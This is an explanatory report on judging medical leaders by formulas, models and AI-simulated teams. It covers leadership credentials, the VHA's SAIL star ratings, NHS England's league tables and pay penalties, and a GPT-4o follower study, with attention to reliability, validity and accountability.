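# Algorithmic assessment of medical leaders and algorithmic advice on critical health-service decisions: accountability and oversight

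## What is assessed, what is advised on, and by what kind of system

A medical leader runs a health service or a large part of it, for example as a chief executive, chief medical officer or medical director, and need not be a doctor. Algorithmic assessment of medical leaders means judging them wholly or partly by the output of a fixed formula, a trained statistical model or a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots). Some health services already judge hospital directors by computed ratings of their hospitals, and researchers have used AI agents to test leadership skill.

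The same kinds of software can also advise leaders on critical institutional decisions, such as closing a maternity unit or merging two hospitals. These are decisions for a whole organisation that are hard to reverse and can cause people to die or to lose their livelihoods or access to care. An advisory system is software that recommends a course of action on such a decision but has no formal power to make the decision.

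### Appointment and appraisal

Employers appoint medical leaders based mostly on interviews, references and track record. A board usually chooses the chief executive, who has a large say in choosing the chief medical officer and later appraises that person.

In the United States, doctors have largely found their own way into these posts. Kevin Weiss, of the council that accredits American specialist training, said in *What the HALM Is This?* (Angood, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) that medical education had no track for leadership. Meanwhile, he said, single hospitals had grown into multi-billion-dollar systems, and doctors in senior posts found themselves in talks about mergers and private equity.

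Some employers have written their own criteria for assessing leaders. Bogosian, Gainer and Lee (2026), in *Transforming Medical Leadership*, present a list of 11 competencies that the Mass General Brigham Medical Group in Boston drew up to identify, develop and evaluate physician leaders. The list is based on interviews with 20 high performers. Interviewing only high performers is a reasonable way to find out what good leaders do, but it cannot show which of those habits weaker leaders lack.

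The UK government plans to let the Health and Care Professions Council bar board-level NHS directors in England, and the managers who report directly to them, for serious misconduct. NHS Employers expected a formal consultation in late 2026. The register will list people who are unfit for senior posts, as NHS Employers stressed, and no one will have to pass an assessment to stay off it.

### Three credentials and who awards them

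American doctors can now earn certification in Health Care Administration, Leadership, and Management (HALM), which is a formal statement by a recognised body that they meet a set standard. HALM is a subspecialty that doctors add to an existing specialist certificate. Four specialty boards sponsor it, and one of them, the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM), runs the exam.

Under ABEM's *Health Care Administration, Leadership, and Management Eligibility Criteria for Certification* (2024), applicants can qualify by completing an accredited fellowship of 12 or 24 months. Until the end of 2030, they can also qualify through experience if they have spent 36 of the past 84 months in a senior post, with at least half their time going to high-level management of staff, data and budgets. Those who have finished an unaccredited fellowship of a year or more need only 24 months of experience.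 The applicant's direct supervisor, who for a chief medical officer is the chief executive, must confirm the experience.

ABEM scheduled the 2026 exam for 9 to 23 November, and candidates can sit it at home. In the outline in ABEM's *Get certified in Health Care Administration, Leadership, and Management (HALM)*, the business of health care, including finance, has the largest share of questions (17%), followed by patient safety and quality (14%) and organisational leadership and communication (13%). According to ABEM's *Health Care Administration, Leadership, and Management Certification Examination Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), ABEM converts the number of correct answers to a standard scale, so that all candidates face the same standard, and passes everyone who reaches 500. A panel of physicians who practise in the field set the passing score. There is no quota, and 75% of candidates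 passed. ABEM scores the exam, and each sponsoring board approves its own applicants, according to ABEM's *Health Care Administration, Leadership, and Management FAQs*.

The Certified Physician Executive credential (CPE) is older and more loosely structured. The American Association for Physician Leadership (AAPL) endorses it, and the separate Certifying Commission in Medical Management awards it. More than 4,400 physicians have earned it since 1997, according to AAPL's *Certified Physician Executive*, and holders keep it by staying active members of the association. AAPL requires two years of leadership experience, three years of clinical practice after training, specialist certification at some point, and either the association's own curriculum or a management degree plus two of its core courses. A supervisor must write in support or, if that isn't possible, another senior health leader.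 The commission's Credentials Committee reviews the application. Successful applicants submit three assignments and attend the Capstone, a three-and-a-half-day course that ends in a presentation. AAPL's *Congratulations CPE Inductees* (2021) attributes the recognition of new holders to the Capstone's cohort leaders, the Credentials Committee and the commission's board.

Fellowship of the Royal Australasian College of Medical Administrators (RACMA) requires much more. The college trains doctors who run health services in Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Medical Council has accredited its programme since 2008, and fellowship leads to registration as a specialist (RACMA, 2019). RACMA's *Fellowship Training Program Requirements Policy* (2025) requires at least three years' full-time supervised practice in an accredited post, five master's-level subjects and an oral exam, which candidates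 can attempt up to four times. Doctors in the 2025 version of the programme also complete 29 workplace-based assessments, two rounds of 360-degree feedback (a survey of the people who work around the candidate) and a written and spoken critique of a business case. By the end, their supervisor must rate them at least competent in all eight of the college's domains of practice.

College committees decide whether a candidate has finished the programme, but finishing only entitles the candidate to apply for admission. Under RACMA's *Membership Policy* (2025), the college's board makes the final decision and may refuse an applicant without giving reasons, though the applicant can ask for reconsideration, review or appeal.

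### What leaders asked for in 2025

Despite that much assessment, several participants at RACMA's own 2025 conference saw no effective framework for teaching future medical leaders, let alone effective methods of assessing their progress and capabilities, according to *The Future of Medical Leadership* (Loh and Eleftheriou, 2025).

The complaint can hardly be about a shortage of assessments. It may partly concern the older version of the programme, in which workplace-based assessments were optional. A likelier explanation lies in the list of what participants thought a chief medical officer will need by 2030. They named eight capabilities:

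- adaptability under uncertainty
- a grasp of systems and policy
- communication and influence
- ethical and emotional intelligence
- literacy in data and AI
- executive discipline
- stewardship of culture and people
- curiosity about what is coming

An exam can test whether someone understands how hospital funding works, but it is much harder to examine whether that person will create a workplace where a junior nurse dares to report a surgeon. Participants put the most emphasis on emotional intelligence, executive discipline and political acumen.

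They also proposed ways to tell whether better-prepared leaders make a difference: clinical outcomes, waiting times, bed flow, staff satisfaction, sick leave, retention, succession planning and reforms led by chief medical officers. Most of these depend on the whole organisation, so a leader is only one of their causes.

Participants often discussed AI, but as an aid to leaders rather than a way to assess them. They hoped for future systems that would predict health risks earlier, show patient outcomes and clinician activity on live dashboards, and summarise long discussions automatically. The report is an insiders' account of a discussion, because Loh is RACMA's president and Eleftheriou is a principal at Nous Group, the consultancy that helped to run the sessions. It shows what some medical leaders feel they lack, but not how many agree.

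### Formulas, predictors and language models

A fixed formula turns inputs into an output by a rule that people wrote down beforehand. One example is the pass rule for RACMA's oral exam, which RACMA's *Conduct of Oral Examination Policy* (2025) calls an "algorithm". At each of four stations, candidates have 20 minutes to prepare a response to a scenario and 20 minutes with two examiners, called censors. Each censor scores the candidate out of 15. The two then discuss their scores, change them if they wish, and add them to make a total out of 30. Candidates who score at least 18 at every station pass, and those who score below 18 at two or more stations fail. Those who score below 18 at only one station may take a fifth, and pass if they score at least 18 there.

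Under this rule, a candidate with four scores of 18 passes with a total of 72, while a candidate with scores of 30, 30, 17 and 17 fails with a total of 94. A composite score, which weights several measures and adds them into one number, would rank the second candidate higher if the weights were equal. Someone at the college decided that high scores elsewhere, however high, cannot make up for two weak stations, and because the rule is written down, anyone can see that choice and argue with it.

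A trained predictor gets its weights from past cases. For example, a model trained on several years of a hospital's patient records, including who came back within 30 days, can estimate each new patient's chance of readmission. No one sets the weights by hand, and they reflect whatever patterns the records contain. This matters more when the cases are job applicants. A model trained on a hospital group's past appointments would learn to favour the kind of people the group used to appoint, who were not necessarily good at the job.

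A language model produces text in reply to text. Hospitals use such models to draft clinic letters from recorded consultations, and the same software could read CVs and write a paragraph on each. It may rank the same CV differently on a second run. The reasons it gives for a ranking may have little to do with how it produced the ranking, which makes the ranking harder to defend.

### From supplying information to deciding alone

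Suppose a hospital group has forty applicants for chief medical officer. Software supplies information if it puts each applicant's experience, qualifications and references into one table. It recommends if it proposes six names and leaves the panel free to interview others. It decides subject to review if it sends rejections to the other thirty-four unless a panel member steps in. It decides alone if it sends those rejections and nobody can stop them.

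Human review here means that a person with the authority, time and information to reject an output examines it. A panel member who receives thirty-four names late on a Friday, with no CVs attached, lacks the time and information to review them.

A system's role depends on how people use its output, so neither the type of technology nor the contract is enough to establish it. A language model may only summarise, while a two-line formula can be used to reject people. If a panel only ever interviews the six people a system proposes, the system is in practice choosing the shortlist, regardless of the contract terms.

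By this measure, some certification is already algorithmic. RACMA uses a rule to decide who passes, but the censors moderate the scores before applying it, a committee endorses the results, and candidates can appeal. ABEM allows less review. Physicians set the pass mark and ABEM checks how each question performed, but after that the number of correct answers determines the exam result, and ABEM does not offer a rescore.

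A check in late 2026 of the rules for HALM, the CPE and RACMA fellowship found no provision that lets a trained predictor or a language model decide who qualifies. The check covered no other certifying bodies, so other bodies may have one. AI is used in medical exams in other ways. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's *Artificial intelligence, medicine and education* describes its use to generate questions and to adapt a test to the person taking it. The USask College of Medicine's policy, *AI Use in Assessment Development for UGME Program*, allows AI to help write and analyse assessments but not to replace expert judgement. These Canadian examples concern doctors in general and medical students, not medical leaders.

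### Who answers, and whether the score means anything

Suppose the hospital group appoints the applicant its software ranked highest. A year later, it emerges that she ignored repeated warnings about a surgical unit and that patients have died.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The chief executive must explain to the board why the group chose her, and "the software ranked her first" is a poor explanation if he cannot say what the ranking measured. Human decisions can also fall short of this standard. A RACMA applicant whom the board turns down has no right to reasons, although a candidate who fails the oral exam can check the result against a published rule.

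To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. A panel member who had heard about a candidate's record of brushing off complaints, and kept quiet, deserves blame even if nobody calls him to account. Liability is legal exposure to damages or penalties. The group may have to pay bereaved families even though no panel member acted badly, or face a discrimination claim from an applicant the software rejected. Accountability, moral responsibility and liability can fall on different people, so it helps to ask about each separately.

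Whether the group should have trusted the ranking depends partly on its reliability, which is how far a score would repeat if somebody assessed the same person again. If a second panel, or a second run of the software, would have ranked her ninth, her first place was largely luck. RACMA's censors score candidates independently before they confer, and the college later compares scores across censors, because a candidate's result should not depend on which censor assesses them.

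Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. A very reliable measure can still be invalid for its purpose, as height would be for ranking applicants. Researchers often report validity as a correlation with a later or better measure, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores at appointment correlate at 0.3 with ratings of performance three years later, they account for only 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in those ratings. Unreliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 limits the correlation to 0.7.

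A test can be valid for one use and not for another. A good HALM result is fair evidence that a doctor knows health law and finance, but much weaker evidence that she will act on a warning about a surgical unit. In a panel discussion that Angood and colleagues transcribed, Richard Hawkins, head of the umbrella organisation for American specialty boards, said that certification was associated with better care in every specialty that had studied the question. Those studies concerned clinicians treating patients, and HALM had only just begun at the time.

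The hospital group cannot answer the question from its own experience either, because it appoints one person and never learns how the other thirty-nine applicants would have done. It has to use evidence from larger studies or measurable results from the hospitals that the applicants have already run.

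## Scoring leaders by their hospitals' results

A hospital's results are the most obvious evidence about the person who runs it, and two public health systems have built formal scores from them. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, gave each hospital one to five stars and used the underlying results in its director's appraisal. NHS England ranks hospital trusts (NHS bodies that each run one or more hospitals), and the government has tied executives' pay rises to the same framework. Both scoring systems use fixed formulas and apply to medical leaders themselves, so they provide unusually direct evidence about algorithmic assessment.

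### How the veterans' hospitals got their stars

VHA began using its rating system, Strategic Analytics for Improvement and Learning (SAIL), in 2012. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined it in *Veterans Health Administration Past Performance System Recommendations Have Not Been Implemented* (2019). VHA weighted 27 quality measures for each medical centre, in areas such as deaths in acute care, access to care and staff satisfaction. It combined them into one score and ranked the centres by it. The lowest 10% started with one star, the next 20% with two, and so on up to five.

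Because the stars depended on rank, they could not show whether care was good enough. If every centre had halved its death rate in the same year and nothing else had changed, 10% would still have started with one star.

VHA then cut a five-star centre to four stars if its death rate was high, and could lift a one-star centre to two if it beat the worst 10% of US hospitals on certain outside measures. In 2018, 146 centres received stars, so about 15 would have started with one star, but only about nine (6%) finished with one.

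### From stars to a director's appraisal

VHA appraised each director on five elements. It rated each element from level 1 to level 5, multiplied the rating by a fixed weight and added the results to get a summary score. The most heavily weighted element, "Results Driven", made up 40% of the score in 2018 and was based entirely on the medical centre's performance. Of that 40%, SAIL results contributed 25 percentage points and other performance data contributed 15. VHA used the summary score to identify candidates for pay rises and bonuses.

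A director rated at level 4 on every element has a summary score of 4.0. If her rating for Results Driven falls to level 2, she loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points and drops to 3.2. The other four elements together carry 60% of the weight, so raising them all to level 5 would add back only 0.6 points. Even top ratings for elements such as leading people and building coalitions would therefore not fully make up for the hospital's poor results.

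Other parts of the appraisal also used hospital results. In 2018 the element for leading change drew on SAIL's mental health results, and the element for leading people drew on the staff survey. VHA officials told GAO that they also considered whether a centre had improved since the previous year, and made allowance for directors who had taken over a poor hospital partway through the year. These allowances are sensible, but they depended on officials' judgement, so a director could not work out in advance how much they would help her.

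From 2016 to 2018, VHA also sent out each year's criteria late, so they reached the regional networks in November or December, near the end of the first quarter of the appraisal year. Two of the four directors GAO spoke to were frustrated at not having a full year to meet expectations. The other two said they could anticipate the expectations.

### Two evaluations and nobody to act on them

VHA already had two evaluations of SAIL when GAO began its audit. An internal review in February 2014 found problems with the system's validity and reliability and made 22 recommendations, including one to stop using the overall star ratings for accountability. An outside review by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, delivered in April 2015, cost about $325,000 and made 19 more recommendations.

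According to the outside review, the stars could misclassify hospitals because centres with almost the same composite score could receive different stars, while centres with very different scores could receive the same star. Any system that divides a continuous score into bands has this weakness. The reviewers also told VHA to decide whether SAIL was for improvement or accountability, because it would need a redesign to do both.

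VHA assessed neither set of recommendations. It had made no office responsible for doing so, and nobody else had the task once the officials who had received the reports left. Staff in several VHA offices did not know that anyone had ever evaluated SAIL. For about four years, VHA used SAIL to hold directors to account while nobody was responsible for addressing its known faults.

GAO visited four medical centres and their regional networks and heard similar doubts, although it cautioned that so small a sample could not represent the whole system. Officials at one centre said that weighting deaths heavily magnified small differences, so a one-star hospital could look much worse than it was. Officials at two centres said that length of stay might reflect how staff coded a patient's record more than the quality of care.

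VHA also automatically put one-star centres on a high-risk list, and it could eventually replace the leaders of a centre that kept declining. No centre had reached that stage by January 2019. But only a few months after one centre rose from one star to two, its leaders received a letter warning that they could lose their posts. They found the letter demoralising, and it did not identify anything specific to improve.

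VHA dropped the star ratings in December 2019, eight months after GAO reported.

### How NHS England turns measures into ranks

England's league tables date from September 2025. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* describes the calculation behind them. The calculation is automated, and its code is public.

First, each measure gets a score from 1.00 (best) to 4.00 (worst). Some measures have a target. If the target is 80%, every trust that reaches 80% scores 1.00, the best of those that miss it scores 2.00, the worst scores 4.00, and the others fall in between according to their rank. A trust at 79.9% can score a full point worse than a trust at 80%. Other measures use fixed bands or spread all trusts out by rank.

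NHS England then averages the scores. It gives each measure equal weight, except that three infection rates share the weight of one measure. The average puts the trust in a segment:

- segment 1 if it is below 1.94
- segment 2 from 1.94 to 2.33
- segment 3 from 2.34 to 2.77
- segment 4 above 2.77

NHS England derived these cut-offs from the previous year's results. The outer cut-offs lie about one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above and below the average score of 2.34. Unlike SAIL, this system has no quota for the bottom group, though many of the individual scores still depend on how other trusts did.

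A trust in financial deficit cannot be placed in a segment better than 3, whatever its average score. Finance is also one of the measures in that average, so it affects the trust's placement twice.

The last step in NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* is to rank trusts, first by segment and then by average score within each segment, so a trust in segment 3 always ranks below every trust in segment 2.

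### The table of September 2026

NHS England's *Acute trust league table*, published on 10 September 2026, ranks 134 trusts. Five of them show how much depends on the rules:

| Trust | Average score | Segment | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Jones and Agnes Hunt Orthopaedic Hospital | 1.89 | 1 | 16 |
| Royal Devon University Healthcare | 2.30 | 2 | 32 |
| Royal Berkshire | 1.89 | 3 | 33 |
| Portsmouth Hospitals University | 2.77 | 3 | 115 |
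| Lewisham and Greenwich | 2.78 | 4 | 116 |

Royal Berkshire has the same average as the orthopaedic hospital but ranks 17 places lower because of the deficit rule. That rule alone puts 22 trusts in segment 3, three of which would otherwise be in segment 1. Portsmouth and Lewisham differ by a hundredth of a point but are in different segments.

Eight of the top ten trusts are specialist hospitals, such as those for heart, eye or cancer care, and no specialist trust is in segment 4. Specialist hospitals mostly treat patients by appointment and few run a general emergency department, so their leaders avoid some of the hardest pressures in the health service. NHS England warns that a higher rank does not mean a trust is better, and publishes each trust's type so that readers can compare similar trusts.

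It also publishes a range for each trust's average. In its example, one trust near the top could plausibly rank anywhere from 3rd to 90th, because it did very well on some measures and badly on others.

Movement between segments is a poor guide too. In the last quarter of 2025/26, 48 trusts changed segment for reasons other than the deficit rule, but NHS England judged only 18 trusts' scores to have changed significantly. Some of those 18 changes may have been due to chance, since a test at the 95% level would flag around ten of the roughly 200 trusts even if nothing real had changed. In the same quarter, six acute trusts moved 30 places or more, according to HSJ's *Biggest climbers and fallers in trust league table*.

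### What the results do to pay and jobs

NHS England's *Very senior managers (VSM) pay framework* covers executives and other top managers, and aims to link pay more closely to performance. Ministers told the UK Parliament that employers could pay the best performers a bonus of up to 10%, and that leaders of the poorest-performing organisations would lose their annual rise. According to NHS Providers, which represented trusts, managers in post for less than two years still get the rise, and those who move to a struggling organisation can earn 15% extra for up to 24 months.

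The government has used the penalty. In October 2025 Jo Lenaghan, then NHS England's interim workforce chief, named 18 trusts and three integrated care boards, which plan local services, in *Very senior managers pay award for 2025/26* (2025). Their managers would not get that year's pay rise unless they were exempt. The rise was 3.25%, according to DHSC, the health department, so a chief executive on £200,000 who was not exempt would have missed out on £6,500 a year. The rule does not reduce existing salaries. Lenaghan's list does not give the number of managers who missed the rise.

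All of those organisations were in segment 5, a category for organisations in NHS England's Recovery Support Programme. The most recent had entered the programme in January 2025, months before the first league tables came out, so the tables did not put them on the list. Five trusts in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight had entered on a single day in June 2023, along with the board that plans care for the area. Five leadership teams are unlikely to have failed separately on the same day, so a problem common to the area is a more likely explanation.

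Chief medical officers on a hospital consultant's contract received the doctors' pay rise regardless, and only their extra pay for management was at risk. A finance director at the same trust could lose the rise on her whole salary.

The rules for 2026/27 are unsettled. The government awarded 3.0%, but NHS England's *Very senior managers pay award for 2026/27* advised pay committees to hold it back until ministers had confirmed who would qualify. MiP, the managers' union, said that ministers were considering extending the penalty to segments 3 and 4. Based on the September 2026 table, executives at 102 of the 134 acute trusts could then face it. MiP opposes withholding rises from executives "irrespective of their personal performance", and said the independent pay review body had also identified risks in the approach.

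That count of 102 helps to interpret another figure. Trust the Evidence's *NHS*, a newsletter article, used one person's dataset of pay at 93 acute trusts and found that 77% of the executive salary bill went to trusts in segments 3 and 4. In September 2026, 76% of acute trusts were in those segments. The share of pay is therefore about what one would expect if pay had nothing to do with rank, and does not show that failure is rewarded.

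Leaders' jobs can also be at stake. In March 2026 the government chose five trusts for an intensive recovery programme that could include replacing their leaders. The health department attributed the trusts' problems to structural constraints and financial imbalance, not lack of effort, according to Eastern Eye's *NHS satisfaction rises for first time since 2019, report reveals*. All five were in segment 4 that September. If the department is right, new leaders will face the same constraints, although the programme also offers money for buildings and could merge or split trusts.

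### The case for the tables, and the replies

The UK government says the tables make the service more transparent, reward high performance and show where to intervene. These claims have some merit. A board that has been told for years that its hospital is improving can see from the tables that most similar hospitals are doing better, and so can local newspapers. The government has also tried to avoid punishing people who take on the hardest jobs, through the two-year exemption and the extra pay.

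NHS Providers, which has since merged with the NHS Confederation to form the NHS Alliance, accepted in *NHS league tables* that the tables could drive improvement and strengthen accountability if the data are robust and NHS England explains their limits. In its evidence to the pay review body, *Senior Salaries Review Body 2026/27*, it asked that the tables not unfairly penalise leaders and warned that delays in announcing segments could damage morale and retention.

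The King's Fund, a health think tank, objected to giving each trust a single rank. It found no consistent relationship between a trust's ranks on four-hour waits in A&E, 18-week waits for planned treatment and prompt cancer diagnosis. A single rank also covers every site a trust runs, and Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust runs ten hospitals. In *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025), Thea Stein, head of the Nuffield Trust, another think tank, complained that the calculations leave out many clinical outcomes. By November 2026 the Health Foundation, the charity that published *Snakes and ladders* (2026), was calling for a simpler and more consistent design.

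The King's Fund's finding that trusts with good results in one area do not tend to have them in others matters for judging leaders as well as for choosing a hospital. The same chief executive is in charge of A&E, surgery and cancer care, so if the quality of the chief executive were the main cause of a trust's results, good results in these areas should tend to occur together. The finding suggests that much of the difference arises in particular departments, or that leaders improve one thing at the expense of another, and an average would not show either.

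### How much of the result belongs to the leader

The trust ranked last in the first tables was the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn, where props were holding up the ceilings, according to the BBC's *Best and worst-performing NHS Trusts in England named*. A year later it was 132nd of 134. Nobody can rebuild a hospital in a year, and a new chief executive would inherit both the building's condition and the score.

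Debts pass from one leader to the next in the same way. In the last quarter of 2025/26, 108 trusts were in deficit. From a new leader's first day at one of them, the trust can be rated no better than segment 3, however well it treats patients. Mergers can also lower a leader's score. NHS England notes that a good trust's results may fall when it takes over a struggling one, because it inherits long waiting lists. A capable leader's score can therefore drop because they agreed to help.

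Some of the data may also predate the leader. NHS staff survey results come out once a year, so a chief executive who arrives in January can spend months with a score that partly reflects how staff felt about her predecessor.

One way to separate a leader's effect from the hospital's is to check whether ratings stay the same over time. GAO found that 87% of the 127 veterans' centres with stars in both 2013 and 2018 were within one star of their 2013 rating. Much of this stability could be due to chance, because there were only five ratings and the middle one was the most common. If VHA had assigned the 2018 mix of stars at random in both years, about two-thirds of centres would still have been within one star. About 35% kept exactly the same rating, compared with about 26% expected by chance. The ratings were therefore somewhat stable, but many changed, and GAO did not compare those changes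 with changes of director.

A more direct test is to follow leaders who change hospitals. If a chief executive is unusually good, the hospitals she joins should do better under her than under other chief executives. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied chief executives of English NHS hospitals and found little evidence that individual executives changed their hospitals' measured performance.

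The finding is strong evidence against treating a hospital's score as a measure of its leader, but it does not show that leaders have no effect. Some chief executives leave before their decisions show up in the data. Appointment panels may also screen out the worst candidates, leaving the rest too similar for a study to tell apart. And a leader who ignores warnings about one surgical unit can cause deaths without changing the hospital-wide average much.

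A rough calculation shows how often that reading would be wrong. Suppose that differences between leaders cause 10% of the variation in hospital scores, and that good leaders are no more likely to work at easy hospitals than at hard ones. The 10% is an assumption, and the evidence from England suggests it may be too high. The correlation between a hospital's score and its leader's contribution would then be about 0.32 (the square root of 0.10). If both follow a bell curve, about 28% of the leaders in the bottom tenth of hospitals would be better than the average leader. Among the 15 or so centres that started with one star in 2018, that would be about four directors.

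Judging leaders by their hospitals' improvement solves part of the problem, because it accounts for where each one started. But a hospital that scores very badly one year has often had some bad luck, and its score will tend to rise the next year whoever is in charge. The same leader would therefore tend to look good if they arrived after a terrible year and bad if they arrived after an excellent one.

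### When people work on the number

Linking pay to a measure gives people a reason to improve the measure without improving care. In 2014 GAO and other investigators confirmed that veterans had faced long waits for appointments. GAO found that scheduling staff at some VHA facilities had used improper practices that made the waits look shorter. The director of such a facility could have scored better than a director whose staff recorded waits accurately.

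The English formula gives trusts an incentive to withhold poor results, because NHS England leaves a measure out of the average if the trust does not submit data for it. Suppose a trust has ten measures whose scores add up to 24.0, the worst being 4.00. Its average is 2.40, which puts it in segment 3. Without the worst measure, the average would be 20.0 ÷ 9 = 2.22, and the trust would be in segment 2 if it had no deficit. NHS England investigates when data stop arriving, and says it will publicly explain any change in reporting that makes a real difference to a score. This example is not evidence that any trust has withheld data to improve its score.

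Incident reports are even harder to interpret. A hospital where nurses report every error can look more dangerous than one where nurses have learned not to report them. NHS England therefore publishes some safety measures without scoring them. This is wise, because otherwise a chief executive could raise her score by discouraging reports. Daniel Elkeles and Matthew Taylor (2025), who then led NHS Providers and the NHS Confederation, warned of this kind of secrecy when they wrote that league tables, at their worst, can lead to "closed organisational practices".

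### Checks before using a hospital score on a person

A board or pay committee can make most of these checks from published data and its own records:

- Compare the dates. Find out which months each measure covers and when the leader took up the post, and set aside results from before she could have affected them.
- Recalculate the score and find the step that decided it. At Royal Berkshire it was the deficit rule, so the next question is who ran up the deficit.
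- See how close the score is to a cut-off, and how wide its published range is. Nobody should lose a pay rise over a hundredth of a point.
- Compare the hospital with others of the same type and with similar patients. For acute trusts, the dashboard that accompanies CEPA's *Rating the rankings* (2026), by an economics consultancy, shows how the ranks change after adjustment for structural factors.
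- Measure improvement against hospitals that started from a similar position, over several years if possible, so that an ordinary recovery from a bad year does not count as an achievement.
- Look for missing data and for changes in how staff record things. Someone who does not report to the leader should do this.
- Find out who is responsible for the formula, when anyone last evaluated it and what they did about the findings. VHA could not have given a good answer for SAIL.

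Even if the score passes all of these checks, it measures the hospital rather than its leader. The committee also needs evidence of which warnings reached her, what she decided, what money and authority she had, and what her staff say happened next. A bad score justifies asking these questions, but the committee should also ask them when the score is good, because a hospital can rank well overall while one of its units is harming patients. The leader should be able to see and dispute the calculation before anyone decides, whatever legal remedies she may have afterwards.

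## Testing leadership skill directly

A direct test gives every leader the same task, so nobody scores badly because of an old building or an inherited debt. But it is hard to show that success at the task is related to running a hospital well.

The most detailed evidence on a test that uses AI comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). The researchers had 249 volunteers lead teams of people and teams of AI followers simulated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and checked whether the same volunteers did well with both. The study did not set out to test medical leaders, and nobody seems to have published results for them since.

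### A puzzle that nobody can solve alone

The volunteers solved "hidden-profile" problems, which psychologists have long used to study group decisions. Each member of the group knows something that the others don't, and the group can find the answer only by combining what its members know.

In one puzzle, the team had to identify a strange fish and the virus that had infected it, choosing from five possible answers for each. Everyone on the team received eight clues, four shared with the group and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer, while others sounded informative but were irrelevant.

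In a simplified version, the fish could be a Blackfish, Bluefish, Redfish, Yellowfish or Greenfish. The leader's own clue rules out the Yellowfish. Of her three followers, Ana can rule out the Redfish and Ben can rule out the Bluefish, while Carol knows only that Greenfish migrate to find food. A leader who questions all three can narrow it to Blackfish or Greenfish, and should give each a 50% chance. If she talks only to Carol, she still has four candidates, and may wrongly treat the migration as a clue to the answer. The closer her percentages are to the correct ones, the more points she gets.

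Followers could talk only to the leader, through a text chat with a time limit, so she had to decide whom to ask, divide her time and put the answers together. A chief medical officer does something similar when a ward nurse, a pharmacist and a surgeon each know part of why patients are deteriorating.

### Separating the leader from the team

Each volunteer led six human teams and six AI teams, one puzzle per team. About half started with people and the rest with AI, and they returned a day or two later to lead the other type of team. The researchers wrote two sets of puzzles of equal difficulty. The puzzles were new, so their solutions could not have been in GPT-4o's training data.

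The researchers also assigned leaders to human teams at random. A leader can be lucky with one team, but the luck tends to even out over six random teams, so the average score estimates the leader's contribution.

Some of that contribution comes from hard skills, such as fast typing or a talent for logic puzzles. Before the team sessions, the researchers gave each leader a typing test, three puzzles to solve alone and a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They used the results to predict the leader's team scores, and counted the average difference between actual and predicted scores as leadership skill. For example, a leader whose teams were predicted to average 60 points but averaged 68 has a leadership skill of 8 points.

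Differences between leaders explained 50% of the variation in scores among human teams and 57% among AI teams. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below.

### What the correlation of 0.81 means

Leaders' average scores with AI teams and with human teams correlated at 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). With hard skills removed, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 after correction (0.57 to 0.81).

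The correction is necessary because six puzzles measure ability only roughly, and random error in either score weakens the correlation between the two. To correct for this, researchers divide the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Here that square root must have been about 0.83, since 0.67 ÷ 0.83 is 0.81. The corrected figure estimates how closely the scores would agree if every leader had led enough teams to eliminate random error.

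That is the right figure for deciding whether the two tests measure the same ability, but a board choosing a chief medical officer would have the candidate's actual score, which includes measurement error. If both tests are equally reliable, an actual AI score correlates at about 0.74 with the leader's true effect on human teams (0.67 ÷ √0.83). The same calculation for leadership skill alone gives about 0.60, so the AI test would account for 36% of the variation in how well people lead human teams through these puzzles.

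Even 0.60 may be too high. Three solo puzzles measure puzzle-solving ability imperfectly, so some of that ability probably remains in both sets of adjusted scores and makes them agree more than they should.

Other results suggest that the test measures more than intelligence. Leaders who asked more questions did better with both kinds of team, as did those who said "we" and "us" more often and those whose teams took more turns in conversation. Leaders who talked more did no better. Age, gender, ethnicity and education did not predict success on either test. The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and did not require four people to be free at the same time.

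### What the puzzles leave out

Emotion seems to matter less in leading AI teams than human ones. Leaders who wrote in a positive tone got better results from human teams, but the link was weaker and less certain with AI teams. Skill at recognising emotions correlated at 0.45 with success in leading people and at 0.37 with success in leading AI, although that difference could be due to chance. This is a weakness in using AI teams to test medical leaders, because participants at RACMA's 2025 conference placed emotional intelligence among the qualities they emphasised most.

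The AI followers also varied less than human ones, as Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge. The puzzle gives followers no reason to hide clues, whereas a junior nurse may keep quiet about a surgeon because she fears for her job. A leader can therefore be excellent at combining the information she receives but still run a hospital where staff tell her very little.

The researchers describe the test as a proof of concept and say a crucial next step is to compare its scores with success in real jobs. The April 2025 version of their paper, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, was a working paper without peer review.

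The nearest evidence from real jobs comes from *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025), a related study that used only human teams. The researchers found LinkedIn records for 73 of the students and recent graduates who had managed teams in their laboratory. Those who scored one standard deviation higher as managers had 0.16 more promotions a year, against an average of 0.25. This is a large difference, but employers may promote people for reasons other than good leadership. The researchers also counted some moves to a similar job in a richer country as promotions.

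In the same study, 225 managers of grocery stores in South America took short tests instead of leading a team, and the researchers compared their results with 28 months of sales. Managers who were good at a game about assigning workers to tasks did better. Fluid intelligence, which had predicted success in the laboratory, made no clear difference in the stores. Because a predictor can work in a laboratory but not in a grocery store, we can't assume that it will work in a hospital.

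### Interviews and personality questionnaires

Employers can already buy software that scores recorded interviews. The candidate answers set questions on camera, and the software analyses the words, and sometimes the voice and face, to rate personality or competence.

Developers usually train such software to reproduce either an interviewer's ratings or the candidate's own answers to a questionnaire. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which presents a set of recorded interviews for research, cites earlier work that found the reliability of these ratings can affect the validity of the model. Like a model trained on past appointments, the software can also copy the prejudices of the people it learns from.

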